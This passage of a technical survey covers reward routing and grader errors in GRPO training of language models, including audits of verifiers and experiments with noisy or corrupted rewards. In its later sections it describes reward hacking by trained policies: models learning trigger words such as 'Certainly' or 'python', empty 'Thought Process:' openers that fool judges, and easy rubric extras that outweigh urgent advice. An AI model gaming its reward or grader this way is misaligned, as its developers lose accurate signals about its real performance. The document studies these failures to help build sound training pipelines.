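| Higher | 818 | 45 | 95% |
| Much higher | 653 | 9 | 99% |

Under these assumptions, getting back to a precision of 98% means giving up about 30% of the checkable prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the two costs. Let S be the cost of wrongly sending a prompt to the verifier, K the cost of wrongly keeping one from it, and p the probability that the prompt is checkable. Sending the prompt is the better choice when p · K > (1 − p) · S, which means:

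p > S / (S + K)

Let p be the probability that a prompt is checkable. If wrongly sending a prompt to the verifier is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it with the reward model, the threshold for p is 0.8. But p has to be right for the pool in use, and a classifier trained on a balanced set overstates it when checkable prompts are rare. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on balanced data. In a pool with one checkable prompt for every nine others, the same score means a probability of 0.5, and a true probability of 0.8 requires a score of about 0.97.

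The same threshold can also keep very different shares of two pools. Hayrapetyan and colleagues required a score above 0.99 from their finance-relevance classifier because they had found much generic or adjacent material among lower-scoring examples. That threshold kept 34% of the candidates mined from a general reasoning dataset and 90% of the questions generated from finance books. They published both pools with verifiability scores, so a builder can count how many prompts pass each verifiability threshold. Hand labels are still needed to find out how many of those prompts are checkable.

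### RewardAgent and the cost of imperfect routing

Few studies directly measure the harm from routing mistakes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does so for a system called RewardAgent, which scores every response with a preference reward model, ArmoRM, and uses a language model as a router to decide which extra checks to add. The router's prompt describes a constraint check, for instructions that set requirements such as length, keywords or format, and a factuality check, for instructions whose responses may contain claims about the world. The router can choose either, both or neither. It should choose the factuality check for C, neither for D, and probably both for B, since a summary can misstate facts.

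Peng and colleagues call the components that carry out these checks verification agents, and each works in several steps. The constraint check resembles the code score of Weng and colleagues: a language model writes a Python script for each requirement that code can test, and the score is the share of them that the response meets. In the factuality check, the model looks for the main factual differences between two responses and writes queries to settle them. It then gathers evidence from a search engine or its own knowledge and scores both responses. RewardAgent adds everything up:

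r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here x is the instruction and y the response, r_RM is ArmoRM's score, aᵢ is the score from check i, and the sum covers only the checks the router chose. Peng and colleagues set λ and every wᵢ to 1. A routing mistake adds an irrelevant score or leaves out a useful one, but the preference reward model's score is always included, so the mistake is milder than sending C to string matching.

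The RewardAgent paper measures how often the system gives the better of two responses the higher score. In this evaluation, RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a grader notices factual errors, and IFBench tests whether it notices broken constraints. The paper also compares the router's choices with an "oracle" setting that always runs the factuality check on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and the constraint check on IFBench. One version of RewardAgent runs on GPT-4o mini, and the other runs on Llama-3-8B with a small coding model for the constraint check.

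| Benchmark (% of pairs ranked correctly) | GPT-4o mini, own routing | GPT-4o mini, oracle | Llama, own routing | Llama, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 73.1 | 76.7 | 66.4 | 79.5 |
| JudgeBench | 68.2 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 73.1 |
| IFBench | 75.5 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 68.5 |

Imperfect routing lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points with GPT-4o mini. With Llama, it lowered them by 13.1 points on RM-Bench and 20.2 on JudgeBench, but only 1.6 on IFBench. Llama's factuality check was good enough for the system to reach 73.1% on JudgeBench with perfect routing, but with Llama's own routing the system scored 52.9%, barely above the 51.9% that ArmoRM scored alone. A router that seldom called the check would produce this result. A small model seems much better at spotting a length limit than at predicting whether a response will make factual claims.

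Unnecessary checks may also lower accuracy. When Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint check in the GPT-4o mini version with a single score from the same model, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 73.1% to 74.7%.

The oracle chooses one check for each benchmark rather than for each prompt, so a perfect router could do better on prompts that need both checks. More importantly, these tests measure ranking, not reinforcement learning. The researchers considered reinforcement learning too expensive, but they did use RewardAgent to pick the best of 32 responses, where the oracle again did better, and to select pairs for direct preference optimisation. The table therefore shows how routing affects the choice between two finished responses. The harm from routing errors to a policy trained with GRPO could be larger or smaller.

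### Auditing responses with two graders

Hand labels on prompts can show whether the router follows its definition of "checkable", but not whether the chosen grader scores the responses well. To test the grader, a builder can collect the current policy's responses to a sample of prompts, score each response with both the assigned grader and a more trusted one, and read the cases where the two disagree.

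Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, audited an exact-match verifier this way. They gave three models the same 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and sampled eight responses to each. The trusted grader was a program that converts digits, units and percentages to a standard form before comparing answers. For Qwen3-8B, exact matching rejected 64.2% of the correct responses in Japanese, 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. In 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese responses, the model put the answer in angle brackets.

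An average over the three languages would have hidden most of this, so the audit should report results by language. It should also report them by domain, because rule-based verifiers recognise far fewer correct answers in general science than in mathematics. The audit needs live responses because a fixed test set contained the same format variants in every language, and exact matching failed on about 71% of the items in all three. The other two models had their highest rejection rates in English, so a builder should repeat the audit whenever the policy changes. Zhou and colleagues flag a language for closer inspection if the verifier rejects more than 30% of its correct responses and the rates differ by more than 20 points between languages.

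When two graders disagree, the trusted one may be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that passed a coding dataset's original tests but failed a stricter set. As the researchers refined their written criteria, the share of programs they judged actually wrong fell from 68.84% to 47.57%. In the other cases, the stricter tests had rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, expected a different convention or hit a resource limit. Counting every failure on the stricter tests as a false positive would have roughly doubled the apparent number of false positives.

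A small sample can also miss a fault. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that a review of 72 verdicts (three passes and three failures for each of twelve systems) found no mistakes. A search through 116 suspicious verdicts then found 43 false negatives and one false positive. Even if the 72 verdicts had been chosen purely at random, finding no mistakes would be compatible with an error rate of about 4%. An audit therefore needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and a targeted search to find the causes of errors.

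The random sample should cover many prompts rather than many responses to a few prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight responses to the same prompt. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight such responses provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Between those points, a pipeline can send about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small second verifier to keep a running estimate of false negatives. Finding new false positives also requires sampling the rule's acceptances. Responses without a verdict need a separate count here too because, as Xin points out, a verifier that crashes on every input would otherwise appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

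### Prompts whose responses all fail or all pass

A prompt whose responses all get the same reward contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so a routing mistake on it can go unnoticed throughout training. These prompts may also account for most of a verifier's errors. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work. Programs that rejected every response to their task produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false negatives.

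If every response to a prompt fails, the question may be very hard, the stored answer wrong, the check broken, or the prompt open-ended. Three quick tests help to separate these causes:

- Submit the reference answer as a response, then a reworded version of it. If the verifier rejects the reference itself, the check is broken. If it accepts the reference but rejects the rewording, the prompt may need a judge.
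- Score the failed responses with the trusted grader. If it accepts some of them, the verifier is the likely problem.
- Compare the stored answer with several solutions from a stronger model. Agreement on a different answer points to a wrong key.

Agreement between solutions suggests that the tests are broken but doesn't prove it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes five training runs that shared one wrong convention and so produced the same pattern of failures as a broken set of tests would.

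If every response passes, the question may be easy, or the check may cover too little. Submitting an empty or irrelevant response, such as three empty bullets for B, will usually show which.

### Five checks on a learned grader

Learned graders also need testing before a router relies on them, and accuracy alone is a poor test. The *AgentOmnia* team, whose router assigns graders from each task's metadata, compares a candidate reward model with trusted judgments on groups of responses to the same prompt. It gives the model five scores, each with a maximum of 1:

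- Criterion accuracy. The team measures accuracy separately on basic criteria, such as format, and advanced ones, such as complex procedures, then takes a weighted harmonic mean. A model that is right on 98% of 90 basic criteria and 50% of 10 advanced ones has a plain accuracy of 93%, but an equally weighted harmonic mean of 66%.
- Ranking within a group. Kendall's tau-b compares the order of every pair of responses with the trusted order. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The score is (1 + average tau) / 2.
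- Sign of the advantage. Let F₊ be the share of responses with a negative true advantage that get a positive one, and F₋ the share with the opposite error. The score is 1 / [λ / (1 − F₊) + (1 − λ) / (1 − F₋)], where λ sets the relative weight of the two errors.
- Size of the advantage. The score is 1 minus the mean squared error of the advantages, divided by the variance of the true ones, with a minimum of 0.
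- Repeatability. The score is 1 minus four times the average variance when the model scores the same response repeatedly. The factor of four is there because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above a quarter.

Ranking, sign and size matter because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. The table shows the scores that two illustrative graders, X and Y, give to four responses to one prompt, with the resulting advantages in brackets.

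| Response | True reward | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (+1.34) | 0.50 (+1.34) | 0.65 (+0.45) |
| 2 | 0.70 (+0.45) | 0.40 (+0.45) | 0.60 (−0.45) |
| 3 | 0.60 (−0.45) | 0.30 (−0.45) | 0.70 (+1.34) |
| 4 | 0.50 (−1.34) | 0.20 (−1.34) | 0.55 (−1.34) |

X gives exactly the right GRPO advantages, even though its average absolute error is 0.30 and Y's is 0.10. X scores every response 0.30 too low, and GRPO removes this constant error when it subtracts the group mean. Y most strongly reinforces response 3, which should become less likely, and discourages response 2, which should become more likely. Y scores 0.67 for ranking, 0.50 for sign and 0 for size.

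A grader can get the sign of every advantage right and still distort the update. Suppose the true rewards are 0.90, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, and the grader rounds them to 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second response's advantage rises from +0.18 to +1.00, the same as the best response's, and the size score is 0.58. *AgentOmnia* converts rewards to 0 or 1, which can have this effect.

Real judges can also rank results better while having a larger absolute error. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two judges on 56 graded shopping tasks. The judge with the higher rank correlation (0.41 against 0.37) had the larger average error (0.336 against 0.288), though the difference in correlation is small for so few tasks. Training results also suggest that a verifier's accuracy is a weak guide to how much it improves the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite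 a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Inconsistent scoring can flip signs as well. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often this happens if each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. For a response whose true reward differs from the mean of its group of G responses by Δ:

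P(correct sign) = Φ( |Δ| / (σ · √(1 − 1/G)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With eight responses and an error as large as the spread of the true rewards, a response one standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign 14% of the time. At half a standard deviation, the figure is 30%.

Repeatability is easy to measure. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) judged ten fixed responses ten times each, and the verdicts on the rubric's criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that ranking a group's responses in one call, instead of scoring each separately, cut the variance of repeated rewards from 0.026 to 0.016. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would pass this check, so the other checks are still needed. *AgentOmnia* combines the five scores in a weighted sum and sets a minimum for each, so that a high score on one check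 can't make up for a failure on another.

The sign check can also supply the values of S and K used to set the router's threshold. A builder would run both the verifier and the learned grader on responses to a few hundred prompts that score near the threshold, and compare the results with trusted judgments. On the open-ended prompts, S is the verifier's rate of wrong signs minus the learned grader's. On the checkable prompts, K is the learned grader's rate minus the verifier's. If S were 0.4 and K were 0.1, the threshold would be 0.8. Groups with equal rewards have no signs to compare, so the builder would have to count them separately and decide how much weight to give a lost training signal.

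## How misrouted prompts change what a model learns

Estimates of S and K from fixed responses leave out what happens during training, when the policy changes after every update and a misrouted prompt goes to the same unsuitable grader on every pass. Some wrong rewards mainly slow learning, while others stop it or make the policy worse.

### Routing errors in the GRPO formula

Suppose the router wrongly sends prompt C, "What caused the 2008 financial crisis?", to string matching. The stored answer is "the housing bubble and subprime lending", and the policy ends each response with a short conclusion in a marked box. Of eight responses, four are good and four are bad, and one of the good ones happens to box the same words as the stored answer. The table shows each reward with its advantage in brackets.

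| Responses to prompt C | Correct reward | Reward from string matching |
|---|---|---|
| One good response, worded like the reference | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+2.65) |
| Three good responses, worded differently | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.38) |
| Four bad responses | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.38) |

Under string matching, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the matching response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65. The three other good responses get the same negative advantage as the four bad ones. The update therefore makes the policy less likely to explain the crisis through bank leverage or weak regulation, even if those explanations are better than the one that matched.

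Later passes can increase the penalty. If the reference's wording spreads until half the group uses it, the matching responses get +1 and the others −1, so a good answer in different words loses more than twice as much as before. Because the verifier checks only the boxed text, the one matching response could also be a muddled explanation that ends with the reference's wording. In that case the bad response gets +2.65 and all four good ones get −0.38.

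Usually no response matches, and the group is wasted. If each response has a 1% chance of matching, 92% of groups of eight contain no match, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. A lone match in a group of G responses has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses and 7.94 for 64, the group size in DeepSeekMath. GRPO therefore gives a very large weight to a rare accidental match.

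The opposite mistake sends prompt A, "What is 17% of 2,350?", to a preference reward model. The scores below are illustrative.

| Response to prompt A | Rule-based verifier | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|
| "399.5" | 1 (+1.00) | 1.0 (−0.59) |
| 399.5, after two lines of working | 1 (+1.00) | 2.0 (+0.59) |
| 395.5, with headings and a tip on percentages | 0 (−1.00) | 2.6 (+1.29) |
| "400" | 0 (−1.00) | 0.4 (−1.29) |

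The fluent wrong answer gains the most, and the terse right one becomes less likely. The two right answers have an average advantage of zero, as do the two wrong ones, so the policy learns about presentation from this group but not about arithmetic.

If a prompt with a verifiable answer is misrouted to a preference reward model, it keeps changing the policy's style even after the policy answers it correctly every time. A rule-based verifier would give those correct answers equal rewards, and the prompt would stop affecting training. A preference reward model still gives them slightly different scores, and GRPO enlarges the differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four correct answers that score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four that score 2, 12, 22 and 32, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator.

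### How much of the signal survives

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a grader's errors in one number. If FP is the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate, then:

J = 1 − FP − FN

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts good and bad responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad responses more often than good ones.

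The link to GRPO takes two steps. A good response has an expected reward of 1 − FN and a bad one has an expected reward of FP, so the difference is J. Subtracting the group's mean leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives:

E[advantage | good] − E[advantage | bad] = J / σ

In the example for C, the verifier rejects three of the four good responses and accepts no bad ones, so J is 0.25 and the gap is 0.25 / 0.331 = 0.76. This matches the table's averages of +0.38 for good responses and −0.38 for bad ones. Correct grading gives a gap of 2, so the misrouted gap is about 38% of the correct one. That is more than J alone suggests, because σ has also shrunk. If the matching phrase had come from a muddled response instead, J would be −0.25 and the gap −0.76. For a preference reward model, a builder can compute the gap directly from the advantages, and in the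 example for A it is zero.

Rad and colleagues then follow the share of bad responses, p, as training proceeds with learning rate η:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, bad responses eventually disappear, and the size of J affects only how fast. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, bad responses take over. The equation also has a fixed point at p = 1, because GRPO can't reinforce good responses if the policy never writes any. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with random errors in the rewards, learning reversed at about J = 0, as the equation predicts. The type of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the pass rate ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

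An average J for a whole training set can hide a routing problem. Suppose a router gives 90% of prompts a grader with J = 0.9 and the other 10% a grader with J = 0. The average is 0.81, so one might expect learning to be only slightly slower. But if the 10% includes every prompt that asks for an explanation, the policy gets no useful signal about explaining. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a verifier that rejects every answer in one domain. Training in that domain can then at best plateau.

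The formula also assumes that a grader's errors depend only on whether the response is good, which would give all four good responses to C the same chance of acceptance. But string matching accepts one wording every time and rejects the rest, so the policy can raise its reward by changing its words without improving its explanation. Egashira and colleagues call such errors systematic. Random errors don't depend on what the response contains, so the policy can't learn to cause or avoid them.

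### Errors that affect a whole prompt

Misrouting gives every response to a prompt the same unsuitable grader, so the closest experiments corrupt the rewards of whole prompts. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with every reward reversed for a random share of the questions, so that right answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With half reversed, training failed, which fits J = 0.

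Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with only 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

These runs used PPO, not GRPO, and they probably give little evidence about repeated errors. Lv and colleagues plot 150 steps of 128 questions each, which cover about 19,000 of their 57,000 questions, so few questions can have come up twice.

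Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why reversing whole groups does limited damage under GRPO. If every reward in a group changes from r to 1 − r, every advantage A becomes −A. When this happens with probability p, the average advantage is:

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 0.4, a fifth of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. This is only approximate in practice because the size of each update is limited.

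In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on 374 short Python problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups left the average score on held-out problems within 1 point of the clean result, and reversing 30% cut it by about 2 points. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing 40% or more of groups lowered scores substantially.

Plesner and colleagues randomly chose again whether to reverse a problem's reward each time the problem came up, so a problem with a reversed reward on one pass usually had a correct one on the next. Errors on a misrouted prompt can average out only across different prompts, not over repeated passes, and only if what the policy learns from well-graded prompts carries over to the misrouted one.

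#### Answer keys that stay wrong

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, come closer to the case of prompt C. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after corrupting a share of the answer keys in one of two ways. In some runs, the corrupted keys were answers the policy was unlikely ever to write, which is what C's reference usually amounts to under string matching. In the others, they were the policy's own wrong answers, so wrong responses earned the reward. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three others covering science and general knowledge.

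| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics, key never matched | Mathematics, key matches a wrong answer | Other subjects, key never matched | Other subjects, key matches a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects. When 90% of the answer keys were unreachable, the model could learn from only 80 problems, but it still gained more than 11 points in mathematics. When 90% of the keys rewarded wrong answers, it ended up worse than it started. The comparison has no run with clean keys, so it can't show how much the first 10% of bad keys lowered the scores.

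More data makes up for some of the waste. With half the answer keys unreachable, training on 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised the mathematics score from 36.1 to 40.5. A misrouted prompt that never earns a reward may therefore waste little beyond compute, provided the pipeline has other prompts of the same kind with a suitable grader.

That condition matters because the recovery depends on training with similar prompts. Early in training, Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise about equally on problems with right and wrong answer keys, because an update on one problem also improved answers to similar ones. Training on well-graded explanations could likewise improve answers to misrouted ones. If the router misroutes all explanations, any such improvement would have to come from training on other kinds of prompts.

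Yang and colleagues also tested a repair that replaces a key with the policy's most common answer once that answer has become steadily more frequent. When half the keys rewarded wrong answers, the repair raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9. It only works when responses share one short answer, so it wouldn't help with C.

Other experiments with wrong keys give mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested seven pairings of a model and a subject, replacing correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of keys replaced, most pairings performed close to how they did with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, but a Llama model learned the wrong keys almost as fast as the right ones.

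*Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, disputes earlier reports that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only 5%. One reason to doubt such figures is that some supposedly wrong answer keys may be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that built wrong keys from a model's mistakes and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the original references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In that study, the performance loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

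### Errors on single responses

Lv and colleagues did not test errors on single responses because they expected them to matter less than errors on whole questions. Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found that errors on single responses mattered more. Each corrupted run in the table had 10% of its outcomes reversed, and the figures are the best scores on held-out problems, out of 100.

| What the researchers reversed | GLM4-9B | Qwen3-8B |
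|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| All responses to a prompt | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Single responses | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| Single test results | 87.5 | 85.4 |

Errors on single responses or test results lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors on whole groups lowered it by at most 0.9. J is 0.8 in all the corrupted runs, so it can't explain the difference. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

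GRPO's normalisation is a likely explanation. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. If all eight rewards are reversed, they are still equal, and the model still learns nothing from the group. If only one is reversed, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. A single error in a uniform group therefore produces a large, false signal, and uniform groups become common as the policy improves.

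This kind of error comes mainly from inconsistent judges and from fallback designs that score one group of responses with two graders. Misrouting itself usually affects every response to a prompt.

The training set-up also affects how many points the model loses. Gupta and Joshi cite losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent random errors in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, depending mostly on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and no limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. With a drift penalty, the policy that training settles on can depend on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

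### Errors that the policy can trigger

A much smaller error rate can do far more damage if the policy controls when the error occurs. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They then made the verifier accept any response containing a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the pass rate was 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

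The two words led to different habits. With "Certainly", the policy began its response with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. Since every response now earned the reward, learning stalled. With "python", it wrote code-like text that was never executed and put an arbitrary number in the box, so each update reinforced a method that produced wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how often the trigger appears before training and from what they call its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of responses that contain it. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage lead to collapse, and common ones with a positive value lead to a plateau. Rare triggers spread only if they tend to accompany correct answers.

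Misrouted prompts also have triggers. If the router sends prompt B, the summary in exactly three bullet points, only to the bullet counter, the trigger is having three bullets. It will be common from the start because the prompt requires it, and it is part of a good answer, so summary quality will probably plateau. If empty bullets became the usual response, as in the pen example, the conditional advantage would turn negative. If prompt C is scored by string matching, the trigger is the reference's wording, which is rare but may accompany a sound explanation.

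Verifiers that accept nearly right answers can have the same effect. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers that accepted answers within either 10% or 100% of the correct value. For prompt A, a 10% tolerance would accept anything from about 360 to 439. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers fell within the accepted range, and accuracy stalled. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct value halves the range and lowers the verifier's initial error rate, but it led to worse results, apparently because it pushes the policy to guess consistently high or low.

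Systematic false negatives did less harm in the same experiments. When the verifier rejected a common way of formatting formulas, the policy stopped using it and then learned normally. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay. The comparison with C is imperfect because a policy can easily drop a format or change language but can't easily guess the exact words of a reference.

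Real judges also have triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge known to accept empty reasoning openers. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs contained only "Thought Process:". Of 10 other runs against a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, 5 collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which became established within about 170 steps. The fallback judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned failed in the same way.

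Learned scoring can also do serious damage on prompts that a program could have checked. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which a process reward model, a learned model that scores reasoning steps, supplied the reward for the whole response. The reward diverged from accuracy, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. That scorer was not a preference reward model, however, and Yin and colleagues obtained most of the usual gain in mathematics with a preference reward model. So the loss from wrongly keeping a checkable prompt from the verifier could be small or very large, depending heavily on the scorer.

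Occasional correct rewards reduce the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the true verifier on one step in ten, runs that would have reached a plateau recovered, although more slowly than with clean rewards. To prevent collapse, they had to use the true verifier on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept its trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Correct rewards on other prompts might similarly protect a pipeline that misroutes a few. But a policy can behave differently on essay questions and sums, so it might learn a bad habit only on the prompts where that habit is rewarded.

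Some false positives are harmless because the policy never learns to cause them. Gupta and Joshi cite runs with leaky unit tests in which the training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.20.

### Training with weak and strong rubric judges

Rubric judges are a natural choice for C, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when these judges are inaccurate. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that three leading models all rejected.

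| Newly credited criteria that all three models rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science prompts | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the three models' score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical prompts. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

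Consulting three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a check that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and compare the probability it gives those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same kind of responses without seeing the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the policy's peak score from the three models.

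The way a reward combines the verdicts can also do harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with the usual reward, a weighted sum of criteria. On HealthBench, the score for coverage of the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score for meeting physicians' core requirements fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One requirement was to state urgent advice clearly, but in one response the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

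A weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision by adding easy extras. In the same experiments, grouping the criteria and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss, with the wording unchanged. Shorter answers alone recovered almost none. C therefore needs both a rubric judge and a rubric that stops a long list of minor causes from outweighing a failure to explain the main one.

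#### Evidence for cheap judges

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports more encouraging results for rubric training. It compared 12 candidate judges on medical, legal and financial tasks, training policies of up to 8 billion parameters. Three leading models then scored the trained policies. Policies trained with an inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models that scored the policies.

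Another low-cost option, the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, fell 2.7 points short on average and 6.2 points short on one medical evaluation. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing how well the policies trained with it performed, so a builder who picks a judge before training should expect a somewhat larger gap. The researchers didn't train a policy with any of the three leading models, so the experiment can't show whether those models would have produced better policies.

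A judge's agreement with the leading models roughly predicted its usefulness. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had F1 scores of about 0.76 for agreement. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but training with Qwen3-8B, which was judging an identical copy of itself, left the policy worse than before. A much weaker judge, with an F1 of 0.54, slightly improved the 8-billion-parameter policy and made the 1.7-billion-parameter one much worse.

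### How the type of error explains the disagreement

The more optimistic studies mostly test errors that the policy can't exploit. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards of random questions, and Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors on every pass. In both cases, the policy can't make an error more likely by changing its response. Most studies that report collapse involve a word, a format or an empty opener that earns the reward every time. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, conclude that whether the policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

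Persistently wrong answer keys fall between these extremes. The policy can earn the reward by learning the wrong answer to one question, but this doesn't transfer to other questions. Performance therefore tends to fall as the share of wrong keys grows, without a sudden collapse until most keys are wrong.

Much of the apparent conflict over rubric judges comes from treating cheap judges as weak ones. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, agreed with their panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed on more than 90% of each. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* found the same kind of harm once judges became very weak.

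*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used leading models to score the policies against the same kind of rubrics used in training, so its evaluation would probably miss the rubric faults that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges exposed.

The effect of errors depends on the model as well as the type of error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random errors that Qwen models tolerated, but Qwen models may look more robust than they are. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the same model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen many of them before. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Other models will probably tolerate fewer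 errors than these results suggest.

### From grader errors to routing errors

None of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed deliberately changes a router's assignments and then trains a policy on the changed assignments, so applying the studies' findings to misrouting is an inference. The table matches each routing mistake with the most similar experiment.

| Routing mistake | Error it produces | Closest experiment | Likely effect on the policy |
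|---|---|---|---|
| C to string matching, no response matches | Rejects every response | Yang and colleagues, keys never matched | Wasted compute, and nothing learned about explaining |
| C to string matching, some responses match | Accepts one wording, good or bad | Yang and colleagues, keys that match a wrong answer | Drift towards the reference's wording |
| B to the bullet counter alone | Accepts any content in the right format | Egashira and colleagues, "Certainly" | Plateau, or collapse if empty bullets take over |
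| A to a preference reward model | Rewards presentation over correctness | Process reward model on mathematics, cited by Gupta and Joshi | Anything from a small loss to collapse |

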